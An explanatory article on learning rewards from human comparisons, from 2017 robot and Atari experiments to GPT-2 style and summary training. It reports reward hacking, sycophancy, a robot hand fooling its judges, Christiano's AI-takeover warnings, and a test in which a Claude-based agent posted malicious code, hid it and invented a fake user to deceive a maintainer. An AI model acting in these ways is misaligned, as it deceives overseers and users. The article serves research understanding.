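# Learning human preferences to adapt model behaviour: from comparisons of video clips to personalised chatbots

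## How a reward can be learned from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning trains an AI system on people's choices between examples of its behaviour. People see two attempts and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the system then trains to produce behaviour that this model scores highly. Researchers have used the method on simulated robots, video games, image generators and language models, the systems behind chatbots. For language models, it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The method lets people train a system towards a goal they can recognise but cannot write down. However, the system's behaviour then depends on what people choose, and they sometimes choose answers because they are flattering.

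Suppose someone wants a robot to clear the table after dinner. The robot needs a policy, a rule that turns what its camera shows into movements of its arm. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition, in which a policy assigns a probability to every possible action in every situation. A reward is a number that measures how good a piece of behaviour is. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions and receives rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that highly rewarded movements become more likely. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the reply.

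### Why not write the reward by hand?

In traditional reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward. If the robot clearing the table earns one point per plate removed, it can collect every point by sweeping the plates onto the floor. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a real case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that points would reflect progress towards the finish. Their agent (the usual word for a policy acting in an environment) instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

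Scoring highly in a way the designer did not want is called reward hacking, and it is hard to prevent by patching the reward rule. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which collects around 60 examples, discusses a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. Anyone watching would have seen at once that the blocks were not stacked, but a better rule would also have to require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the blue block. It is easy to forget one of these conditions, and a stronger training algorithm is more likely to exploit the omission.

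People could instead demonstrate the task and let the system imitate them, but this works poorly when nobody can demonstrate the task well, for instance with a robot that has many joints and is not shaped like a human. Judging a behaviour takes less skill than demonstrating it, and Zhang and colleagues report one experiment in which an agent trained on people's live feedback became better at the task than its trainers.

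### Comparing and scoring

If the judges gave marks out of ten, the marks would be inconsistent, because one person's seven is another person's five and the same person's standards may drift over an afternoon. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on a crowd-work site, each with 100 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to give numbers or to compare items in pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. For distances between cities, people who compared were wrong 17% of the time, and people who gave numbers 46%. The originality, clarity and relevance of advertising taglines have no right answer, so the researchers counted disagreements instead, and the gap was smaller, at 29% against 31%. Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks, which suggests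 that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting.

Matters of taste are closer to what people face when they judge a chatbot's answers. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the experts' agreement was 0.795 when they compared paintings and 0.697 when they rated them. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements, and the gap tended to be larger for the more subjective qualities.

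The case for comparisons over ratings is weaker for text. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked students to judge machine translations. Agreement (0 for chance, 1 for perfect) was 0.23 with five-point ratings and 0.24 with comparisons. When the researchers corrected for how each student used the scale, agreement on the ratings rose to 0.28, and a model fitted to these ratings tracked translation quality better than one fitted to the comparisons. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, found that professional translators agreed more when they saw two versions side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time. But agreement on which version was better rose only from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to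 German. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) reports that most published findings favour comparisons and cites only one paper that argues the opposite, though Kreutzer and colleagues' results also favour ratings.

Putting two answers side by side may also change what people notice. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators, the people who judge outputs under written instructions, scored chatbot answers from 1 to 7, once singly and once in pairs. The two rounds were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons, which the paper attributes to annotators focusing on different qualities in each format. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that comparison amplifies small and often unimportant differences in tone or style. Its judges were language models, so the finding may not apply to people, but if it does, comparison data will overstate how much tone matters.

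Comparisons are usually quicker than marks and often more consistent, but each one carries less information. A mark out of 100 can take a hundred values, while a choice between two items has only two possible outcomes. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing is better only when its error rate is low enough to make up for this.

### From choices to numbers

To train on choices, one needs a formula that connects them to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, adopted for reinforcement learning. If behaviour A has reward r(A) and behaviour B has reward r(B), then

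P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where exp is the exponential function. Equal rewards give 50%, and the probability climbs towards 100% as A pulls ahead. For behaviour that unfolds over time, such as a video clip of the robot, Christiano and colleagues add up the rewards of all the moments in the clip.

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a behaviour and outputs a reward. Suppose it currently gives 1.2 to a clip in which the robot stacks the plates and carries them to the sink, and 0.4 to a clip in which it carries them one by one. The predicted chance that a person prefers the stacking is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of both exponentials, which is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49), or 69%. Elo ratings in chess predict results in the same way, and a reward gap of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of about 139 Elo points.

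Then a person chooses, and the cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction did. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

- If the person picks the stacking, the loss is −ln(0.69) = 0.37.
- If the person picks the other clip, the loss is −ln(0.31) = 1.17.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons so far. A surprising choice changes the rewards more than an expected one, here a little over twice as much. If 69 of 100 people pick the stacking, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 0.8, so the rewards settle there. The gap therefore reflects how often people choose one clip over the other, but not how much they care, because 69 people with a mild preference produce the same data as 69 with a passionate one.

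Adding a constant to both rewards does not change the probability or the losses. Adding 100, for example, gives rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 and multiplies both exponentials by exp(100), which cancels out of the fraction, so the probability is still 69% and the losses are still 0.37 and 1.17. The model can therefore learn only differences between rewards from comparisons, and the zero point is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues shift the rewards so that they average zero. A high reward does not mean that a behaviour is good, since it may only be the better of two bad ones. This is why Zhao and colleagues needed ratings. They used the paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on to fix the comparisons to an absolute scale.

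### The training loop, and what came before it

In the general scheme, the policy produces some behaviour, and people compare samples of it in pairs. The developers refit the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, and reinforcement learning then changes the policy to raise the predicted reward. The cycle repeats with new behaviour from the changed policy.

The reward model saves human time. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could practically review. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest. Another benefit, according to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that developers can test the reward model separately from the policy.

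The repetition matters because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged. The policy's behaviour changes during training, and it may start doing things that the reward model rates highly but no person would like. New comparisons correct these errors. Developers of language models often also add a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward more the further it moves from the model it started from.

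Most of these ingredients are old. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which an agent learns to predict the approval or disapproval that a trainer signals while watching it act. According to the project's page at UT Austin, the agent then takes whichever action it predicts will bring the most immediate approval, ignoring any later effects. Kaufmann and colleagues trace reinforcement learning from preferences to two groups, Riad Akrour's and Weiwei Cheng's, which introduced it independently in 2011. Akrour's group followed with *APRIL* (2012). *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) had an expert choose between short runs of two policies that began from the same state.

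These systems worked at a small scale. Christiano and colleagues describe Akrour's methods as handling tasks with four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) or small sets of discrete states, and as relying on features of behaviour that the programmers had coded by hand. Wilson and colleagues tested theirs on simulated answers from their own model, without human judges. TAMER worked in simple settings where an agent could learn quickly, and some other systems learned only while a trainer was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues worked at a larger scale, using deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, on robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on Atari games.

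### Four replies to a business plan

More comparisons do not help when the judges are mistaken. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the person judging it believed it was grasping the object. Kaufmann and colleagues note a further, debated worry that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. Four words come up constantly in discussions of such problems with chatbots, and one example is enough to show how they differ. A user who plans to leave her job and put her savings into a café asks a chatbot for its opinion. Her plan assumes 200 customers a day from the first month.

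Helpfulness means serving the user's goals, including by telling her things she would rather not hear. A helpful reply points out that the whole plan depends on the 200 customers and suggests that she run a market stall for a season before signing a lease.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user because it pleases them, regardless of merit. A sycophantic reply might call a user's plan brilliant and her courage inspiring. Some plans are brilliant, so the wording alone does not show whether the praise is sycophantic. That depends on whether the chatbot would have praised a much worse plan just as warmly.

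Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether the methods are fair or unfair. A persuasive reply is meant to talk her out of the lease, perhaps with a calculation of how many months her savings would last. If the figures are right and she can check them, the reply may well be helpful too.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness, and so bypasses their judgement. A reply would be manipulative if it made up a rival bidder for the premises to hurry her, or played on her remark that her family thinks she is timid. Under these definitions, such a reply is also unfair persuasion, though people disagree about where fair persuasion ends.

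A system that trains on approval can gain reward from any of the four. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that could please drivers by giving them useful directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both would earn a high reward. In the café case, suppose 100 users in the same position see the warning and the praise side by side, and 69 choose the praise. The reward model learns to score the praise 0.8 higher than the warning, but the data does not distinguish users who found the praise accurate from those who enjoyed reading it.

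## The 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, tested the method mostly on tasks that already had a hand-written reward, such as making a simulated robot run or winning at Pong. They hid this reward from the agent, which learned only from comparisons, and used it afterwards to measure how well the agent had done. They could not have measured performance this way on a task like clearing a table, which has no such reward.

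To hide the reward, the researchers covered the score shown in Atari games with a black patch. The robot simulations normally stop when the robot falls over, and an agent can learn from this alone that falling is bad, so the researchers removed those endings too.

### From pairs of clips to a reward

The steps of the training loop ran in parallel, so the policy kept training while people compared clips and the reward model was refitted to their answers.

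Most of the judges were contractors with no special knowledge of the tasks. They read a short description of what the agent should do, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The contractor pressed an arrow key to answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell", usually within three to five seconds. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the researchers threw out the "can't tell" answers.

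People need a moment to understand even a very short clip, and beyond that, the time they take grows with the clip's length. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest clips that did not waste this initial effort. On the robot tasks, single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result.

Each robot clip contained between 15 and 60 time steps, and a clip's total was the sum of the reward model's scores for them. Their order didn't affect the total, so a stumble lowered it by the same amount at the beginning of a clip as at the end.

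The Bradley–Terry formula can put the probability of a choice at almost 100%, but real people sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. A random answer picks each clip half the time, so if the formula gives a probability p, the adjusted prediction is

0.9 × p + 0.05

The adjusted probability that the contractor will prefer a given clip can never fall below 5% or rise above 95%. Suppose the reward model gives one clip a reward 10 higher than the other, and the contractor picks the lower-scoring clip by mistake. Without the adjustment, the loss is about 10, and training pulls the two rewards together to reduce it. With the adjustment, the loss is −ln(0.05), or about 3, and narrowing the gap a little hardly lowers it. A single mistake on an easy pair therefore has almost no effect on the rewards.

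The researchers trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and used their average as the reward. To choose which clips to show people, the software drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most. If the predicted chances that a person would prefer the left clip were 20%, 50% and 90%, the software would send the pair to a contractor; if all three were 90%, it would probably skip the pair. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random. The predictions can differ widely on a pair even when a person's answer would do little to improve the models. The researchers would have preferred to select pairs by the expected value of the answer, but left that to later work.

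### What the agents learned

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also ran the experiments with a program in place of the human judges, which always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task.

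With 1,400 automatic answers, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to success, so the agent gets useful guidance earlier. People could also provide such guidance. In the Ant task, the researchers asked contractors to favour clips in which the four-legged robot stood upright, and the human comparisons beat the automatic ones. The original reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

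These results are based on little data. Each robot task had only one run with human feedback, compared with five for each of the other conditions, and in two of the eight tasks one of the paper's authors compared the clips. Training on learned rewards was also less stable.

Results on the seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each. With the automatic judge, agents matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning in Pong and BeamRider. They reached a similar level more slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never caught up. Human feedback was usually about as good as the same number of automatic answers or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues attributed the difference to contractors' mistakes, disagreements and uneven pace of work.

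In Qbert, where a character hops between blocks to change their colour, the agent with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because a clip of under two seconds is hard to follow. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat the ordinary reinforcement learning used for comparison. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any points to learn from, but the contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking.

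Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the human work further would soon bring little benefit.

The method is really meant for teaching behaviour that has no ready-made reward function. The best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Those comparisons amount to roughly 45 minutes of footage, while the policy trained for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting flip was less elegant. In other experiments, a robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to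 stay level with the other cars, although the game gives points for passing them. The evidence for these behaviours is weaker than for the benchmark tasks because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and, with no hidden reward to check against, could only show videos of the results.

### Why the comparisons had to continue

Christiano and colleagues used the automatic judge to test which parts of the algorithm mattered, removing them one at a time. In the most instructive test, they collected every comparison at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

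Early in training, a policy playing Pong misses the ball constantly and seldom wins a point, so comparisons of its clips are likely to teach the reward model a lot about missing and very little about winning. The reward model then captures only part of the goal, and the policy becomes very good at returning the ball but not at winning points, which leads to endless rallies. If the comparisons continue, these rallies appear in the clips. A judge who sees a rally next to a winning shot prefers the winning shot, and the reward model learns to reward winning points as well.

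In the full algorithm, only a quarter of the robot comparisons and 500 of the 5,500 Atari comparisons used clips from the untrained policy. The rest were requested at a falling rate as the agent improved. For Atari, the reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that comparisons of the agent's recent play had enough weight.

The researchers also tested whether the reward model learned better from comparisons or from scores. For the scores, they gave it the exact true reward of each clip and trained it to predict that number. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better. Comparisons can thus make learning easier even when the scores contain no human error.

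### The hand that only appeared to grasp

In the Pong case, the reward model mispredicted the judge's choices, and more comparisons could correct it. In the case of the simulated robot hand, the judge mistook hovering between the camera and an object for grasping the object. The reward model could therefore predict the judge's choices perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI described the case in its 2017 post as one of agents learning to trick their evaluators, though this does not imply that the agents planned to deceive anyone. A movement that looked like a grasp earned the same reward as a real one, and hovering is presumably easier, so training would tend to produce it first.

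More feedback from the same camera would have strengthened the habit. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. The fix was simple because the judges knew what a grasp looks like and lacked only depth information, but someone first had to notice the problem. The post shows a single animation and gives no figures, so it does not establish how common such behaviour was. Still, it is an early, clear example of a policy that won approval without achieving the goal. The same risk exists wherever approval is used as a measure of success, as when Meta used heart reactions as a reward.

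### Do people add up rewards?

Even a judge who sees everything may not prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards, as the formula assumes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) challenges this assumption with two imagined clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within a clip, so the first clip has the higher sum, but most people would probably prefer the second.

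Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. For tasks without chance events, they define it as

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the total reward that a perfect agent could still collect from a given situation. The probability of each choice follows the same formula as before, with the negative of the regret replacing the summed reward.

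For example, suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a door, and it starts five steps away, so V(start) is −5. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the door and ends three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the other, it takes two steps in the wrong direction and ends seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the 2017 formula predicts that people will choose each clip equally often. The regret formula predicts that 98% will choose the clip where the robot walks towards the door.

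When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues compare decisions by their expected results. Buying a winning lottery ticket yields a high summed reward, but it was still a bad decision because tickets lose money on average, and a judge who cares about regret would rate it as bad.

Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, an unlimited supply of comparisons is enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. If people choose by summed reward, this can fail, for example when their choices contain no randomness and so reveal the order of the summed rewards but not the size of the gaps between them. Knox and colleagues also collected human comparisons in a simple grid world. Regret predicted these comparisons better than summed reward did, and the policies learned from it tended to match people's wishes better.

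The 2017 experiments do not show which account is right, because Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip and, for Atari, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Someone following these instructions strictly would have to prefer the car that has not hit the wall yet. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way and that training or the design of the interface can influence them. If so, the written instructions help determine the reward, and a developer who changes them may need to change the formula too.

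Regret also has a weakness, because a judge needs some idea of the best possible behaviour to recognise a shortfall from it. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that people often do not know what the best behaviour is. They suggest that a judge watches the clip and estimates how well the same policy would do if it carried on. The judge would still prefer a robot moving towards its goal to one moving away, but would not need to know the perfect route.

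Assmus and colleagues use this account in an algorithm that trains the policy directly from comparisons of short clips, without a reward model. The algorithm collects several judgements of the same pair, uses the share of votes to estimate how much better one clip is, and adjusts the policy accordingly. In tests on simulated robots and a language model, it beat other methods without a reward model in most settings, and its lead grew with task length. It performed worse when clips were too short or too long, so clip length still requires a compromise, as it did in 2017.

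The dispute over the formula matters less for chatbots. Knox and colleagues show that regret and summed reward give identical predictions when both clips begin in the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete replies to the same prompt nearly meet these conditions if the conversation ends there.

### Training a second agent on the same reward

The 2017 experiments measured how well an agent did when it trained alongside its reward model. A good agent does not by itself show that the reward model has learned the goal. To test whether it had, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

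In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, researchers varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More practice produced better original agents but worse new ones. This is probably because a well-practised agent mostly supplies clips of good running, so the reward model learns to tell good running from slightly better running. A new agent begins by flailing about, which few of the comparisons cover. This is almost the reverse of the Pong failure, where the comparisons covered only a beginner's play.

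A second experiment used a small world with two rooms, in which the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. The original agents had rarely left the inner room, so there were few comparisons from outside it, and the reward model sometimes mistakenly gave places there very high rewards. A new agent could find such a place and stay there. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, these mistaken rewards shrank, and every new agent did at least as well as its original. Averaging made little difference to the original agents, so testing only those would not have revealed the problem.

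These were simple tasks with simulated answers, and the harmful effect of extra practice did not appear in the small grid worlds. However, McKinney and colleagues note that Ibarz and colleagues had already seen new agents fail in Atari games. Developers who need only the original policy can keep it and discard the reward model. Reusing an old reward model to train a new or more powerful system is riskier, because the reward model's training data may not include the behaviour that the new system tries.

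### Christiano on training for high scores

Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping advanced AI under human control. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be pursuing goals and people could no longer stop them. He said that no quantitative model exists for such an event and that any number is a subjective opinion. His own estimate is that the odds would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

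Part of his reasoning, as Wiblin (2026) summarises it in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is that current training produces models whose goal is to get high scores, and that they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to achieve this. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This claim goes well beyond the robot hand example, because the hand needed no goal of its own to exploit a camera angle.

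Christiano's more recent evidence involves systems that act on people directly. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete its task. When the person maintaining the software blocked it, the agent hid what it had done and invented another user to argue that the request was reasonable. The example shows that an AI agent can treat a human judge as an obstacle and try to deceive them, but not that training on human comparisons caused this, because such agents also train on other rewards, such as passing automatic tests.

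Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, told reporters in October 2026 that it is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. Better judging should still help for a while, as the white lines did in 2017. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to work for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, under control.

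## The 2019 experiments: teaching a language model a writing style

Two years after the robot and Atari experiments, Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI applied the method to writing. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), they trained a language model to continue a story cheerfully or with vivid physical description. Readers recognise either style at once, but it is hard to write a rule that scores it.

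The policy was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the web. The researchers trained it further on a collection of books so that it would continue a passage as fiction. They then gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens, and it added 24 tokens (about a sentence) to each.

### Choosing the best of four

The annotators, from the company Scale AI, saw an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the best one. Because reading the excerpt takes time, the researchers offered four options instead of two to learn more from each reading. For the cheerful style, annotators were instructed to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, whatever its mood. For the descriptive style, only physical details counted.

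In an earlier version of the task, annotators gave scores from 1 to 10. As is common with such scores, they were inconsistent and drifted over time. When most scores were 7s and 8s, careless annotators could also pass the quality checks with simple strategies.

The Bradley–Terry formula extends easily to four options. If the continuations have rewards r₁ to r₄, the predicted probability that the annotator picks continuation b is

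P(b) = exp(r_b) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)]

and the loss is −ln P(b), averaged over all the choices. A reward model that cannot tell the continuations apart gives each a 25% chance, for a loss of 1.39. The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign. Anyone who minimised that version would drive the probability of the annotator's choice towards zero, and the reward model would learn to score the winners lowest.

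Judging a text requires some understanding of it, so the reward model started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The policy was then trained on 2 million continuations, about 400 times the number of human choices used in the smallest successful experiments.

### The KL penalty

A policy that trains only to raise a cheerfulness score ends up writing incoherent text. The annotators' choices could not prevent this, because they judged style alone, and at the start they saw only ordinary GPT-2 prose, with no cheerful nonsense to vote against. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They trained the policy on the penalised reward

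R(y) = r(y) − β ln[π(y) / ρ(y)]

where r(y) is the reward model's score for continuation y, π(y) is the probability that the policy writes it, and ρ(y) is the probability that the starting model would have written it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain sentence, that sentence loses 2.3 × β. The average of ln[π(y) / ρ(y)] over everything the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart.

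The formula also determines the best possible policy. Suppose that sentence A currently has a higher penalised reward than sentence B. The policy then gains by moving a little probability from B to A. (The move also changes both penalties, but for a very small move these effects cancel out.) As A becomes more likely, its penalty grows, while B's shrinks, so the gap closes. No further gain is possible once every sentence has the same penalised reward, which we can call c:

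r(y) − β ln[π(y) / ρ(y)] = c

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y) / β) × exp(−c / β)

The last factor is the same for every sentence and only makes the probabilities add up to 100%. The best policy therefore gives each sentence a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / β).

Suppose a model answers a greeting with a cheerful reply 10% of the time and a flat one 90% of the time, and the cheerful reply's reward is one unit higher. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the cheerful reply by exp(1), or 2.72, from 1:9 to 2.72:9, which raises its probability to 23%. With β = 0.2, the factor is exp(5), or 148, and the probability rises to 94%. We can check the first result by setting the flat reply's reward to 0 and the cheerful one's to 1. The cheerful reply's penalised reward is 1 − ln(0.232 / 0.1) = 0.16, and the flat one's is 0 − ln(0.768 / 0.9)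 = 0.16, so moving probability between them can't raise the average penalised reward.

A reply with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward. In practice, training can only increase how often the model writes things it already writes occasionally. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, makes the same point about reinforcement learning in general by comparing it to a sculptor, who needs material to work on.

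In practice, training only approaches the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues measured how close it gets by replacing the annotators with a program that rates how positive a text is. Because they then knew the true reward, they could estimate the optimum. After 2 million continuations the policy was still well short of it, but longer training closed most of the gap.

In the experiments with people, the researchers adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL, which was 10 for the cheerful style and 6 for the descriptive one. At a KL of 10, the policy is typically about 22,000 times as likely as the starting model to write the sentences it produces. Over 24 tokens, that is an average factor of about 1.5 per token.

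### What 5,000 choices taught

Annotators preferred the cheerful continuations of the model trained on 5,000 human choices to those of the original model 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. Each figure is based on 1,024 excerpts, each judged by a majority vote of three annotators. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. In the original model's continuation, someone asks whether he can help them. In one of the trained model's, the constable stands up and smiles, obviously pleased to see them.

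More data hardly helped, with models trained on 20,000 choices winning only 52% and 53% of comparisons against those trained on 5,000. Collecting choices during training rather than all beforehand also made almost no difference, unlike in Pong. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs little data because a model trained on a great deal of text can already distinguish happy passages from sad ones, and the choices mainly identify which kind people want.

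In 77% of cases, however, the policy trained on human choices beat another that the researchers had trained on the program that rates positivity. That program had learned from Amazon reviews, and a cheerful scene in a novel evidently differs from a positive product review.

These results are surprising given how little the annotators agreed. Two annotators chose the same cheerful continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. Two of the paper's authors agreed 62% of the time, and an author and an annotator agreed 44% of the time. The paper's main text wrongly gives 38% as the agreement between authors and annotators, but the table in its appendix has the correct figures. Part of the disagreement is unavoidable because all four continuations come from the same model and are often about equally good. Thousands of noisy choices can still train a good reward model if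 the errors average out, which doesn't happen with errors that most annotators share.

The 88% should also be treated with some caution, because the same pool of annotators supplied the training data and judged the results. It shows that the policy learned the annotators' taste, which Ziegler and colleagues warn may differ from what the researchers care about.

In one training run, a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned the opposite of what annotators preferred. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Training therefore still kept the policy close to natural language while minimising the reward, which pushed it towards ρ(y) × exp(−r(y) / β). Since annotators were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers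 were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any annotator halt a run that has gone wrong, just as any worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line.

### Summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. This took far more data, up to 60,000 human choices for each task. Collecting the choices throughout training worked better than collecting them all at the start. Annotators preferred the model trained the first way in 64% of cases for Reddit and 65% for news.

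The trained model mostly copied. It took 71% of its sentences about Reddit posts, and 98% of those about news articles, word for word from the source. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. A program that copies the first three sentences of the source did even better. Annotators preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, and to the trained model's for 55% and 60%.

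The model copied selectively. Its summaries began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". But GPT-2 already skipped such openings before the training, so the reward model may have learned little more than to reward copying.

One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers told annotators to mark down summaries with information that was not in the text, but gave no instructions about copying. When they checked 30 summaries per task for accuracy, the copying model got 26 right for Reddit and 29 for news. A model that first learned to imitate human summaries and then trained on the annotators' choices copied much less, but it got only 11 right for Reddit and 20 for news, often because it swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together. The original GPT-2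 got only 6 of 30 right on each task. The sentences it happened to copy were usually accurate, so training reinforced copying.

Accuracy only partly explains why annotators preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that annotators also saved time by looking mainly for copying, since checking whether a sentence appears in the article takes seconds, while checking a paraphrase requires reading and understanding the article. Scale had trouble catching this with its quality checks because training the reward model required answers almost immediately. By the time Scale identified a poor annotator, the reward model had already trained on some of that person's choices.

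The agreement figures fit this explanation. For Reddit summaries, annotators agreed with each other 46% of the time but with the authors only 38% of the time, whereas for cheerful text they agreed with the authors slightly more often than with each other. Random carelessness would lower both kinds of agreement, but a shared shortcut makes annotators agree among themselves. The authors labelled only 100 texts for each task, so the difference could be partly chance. If the explanation is right, the reward model correctly predicted what annotators would choose, as in the case of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. A similar problem arises in chatbots when annotators favour answers that agree with them.

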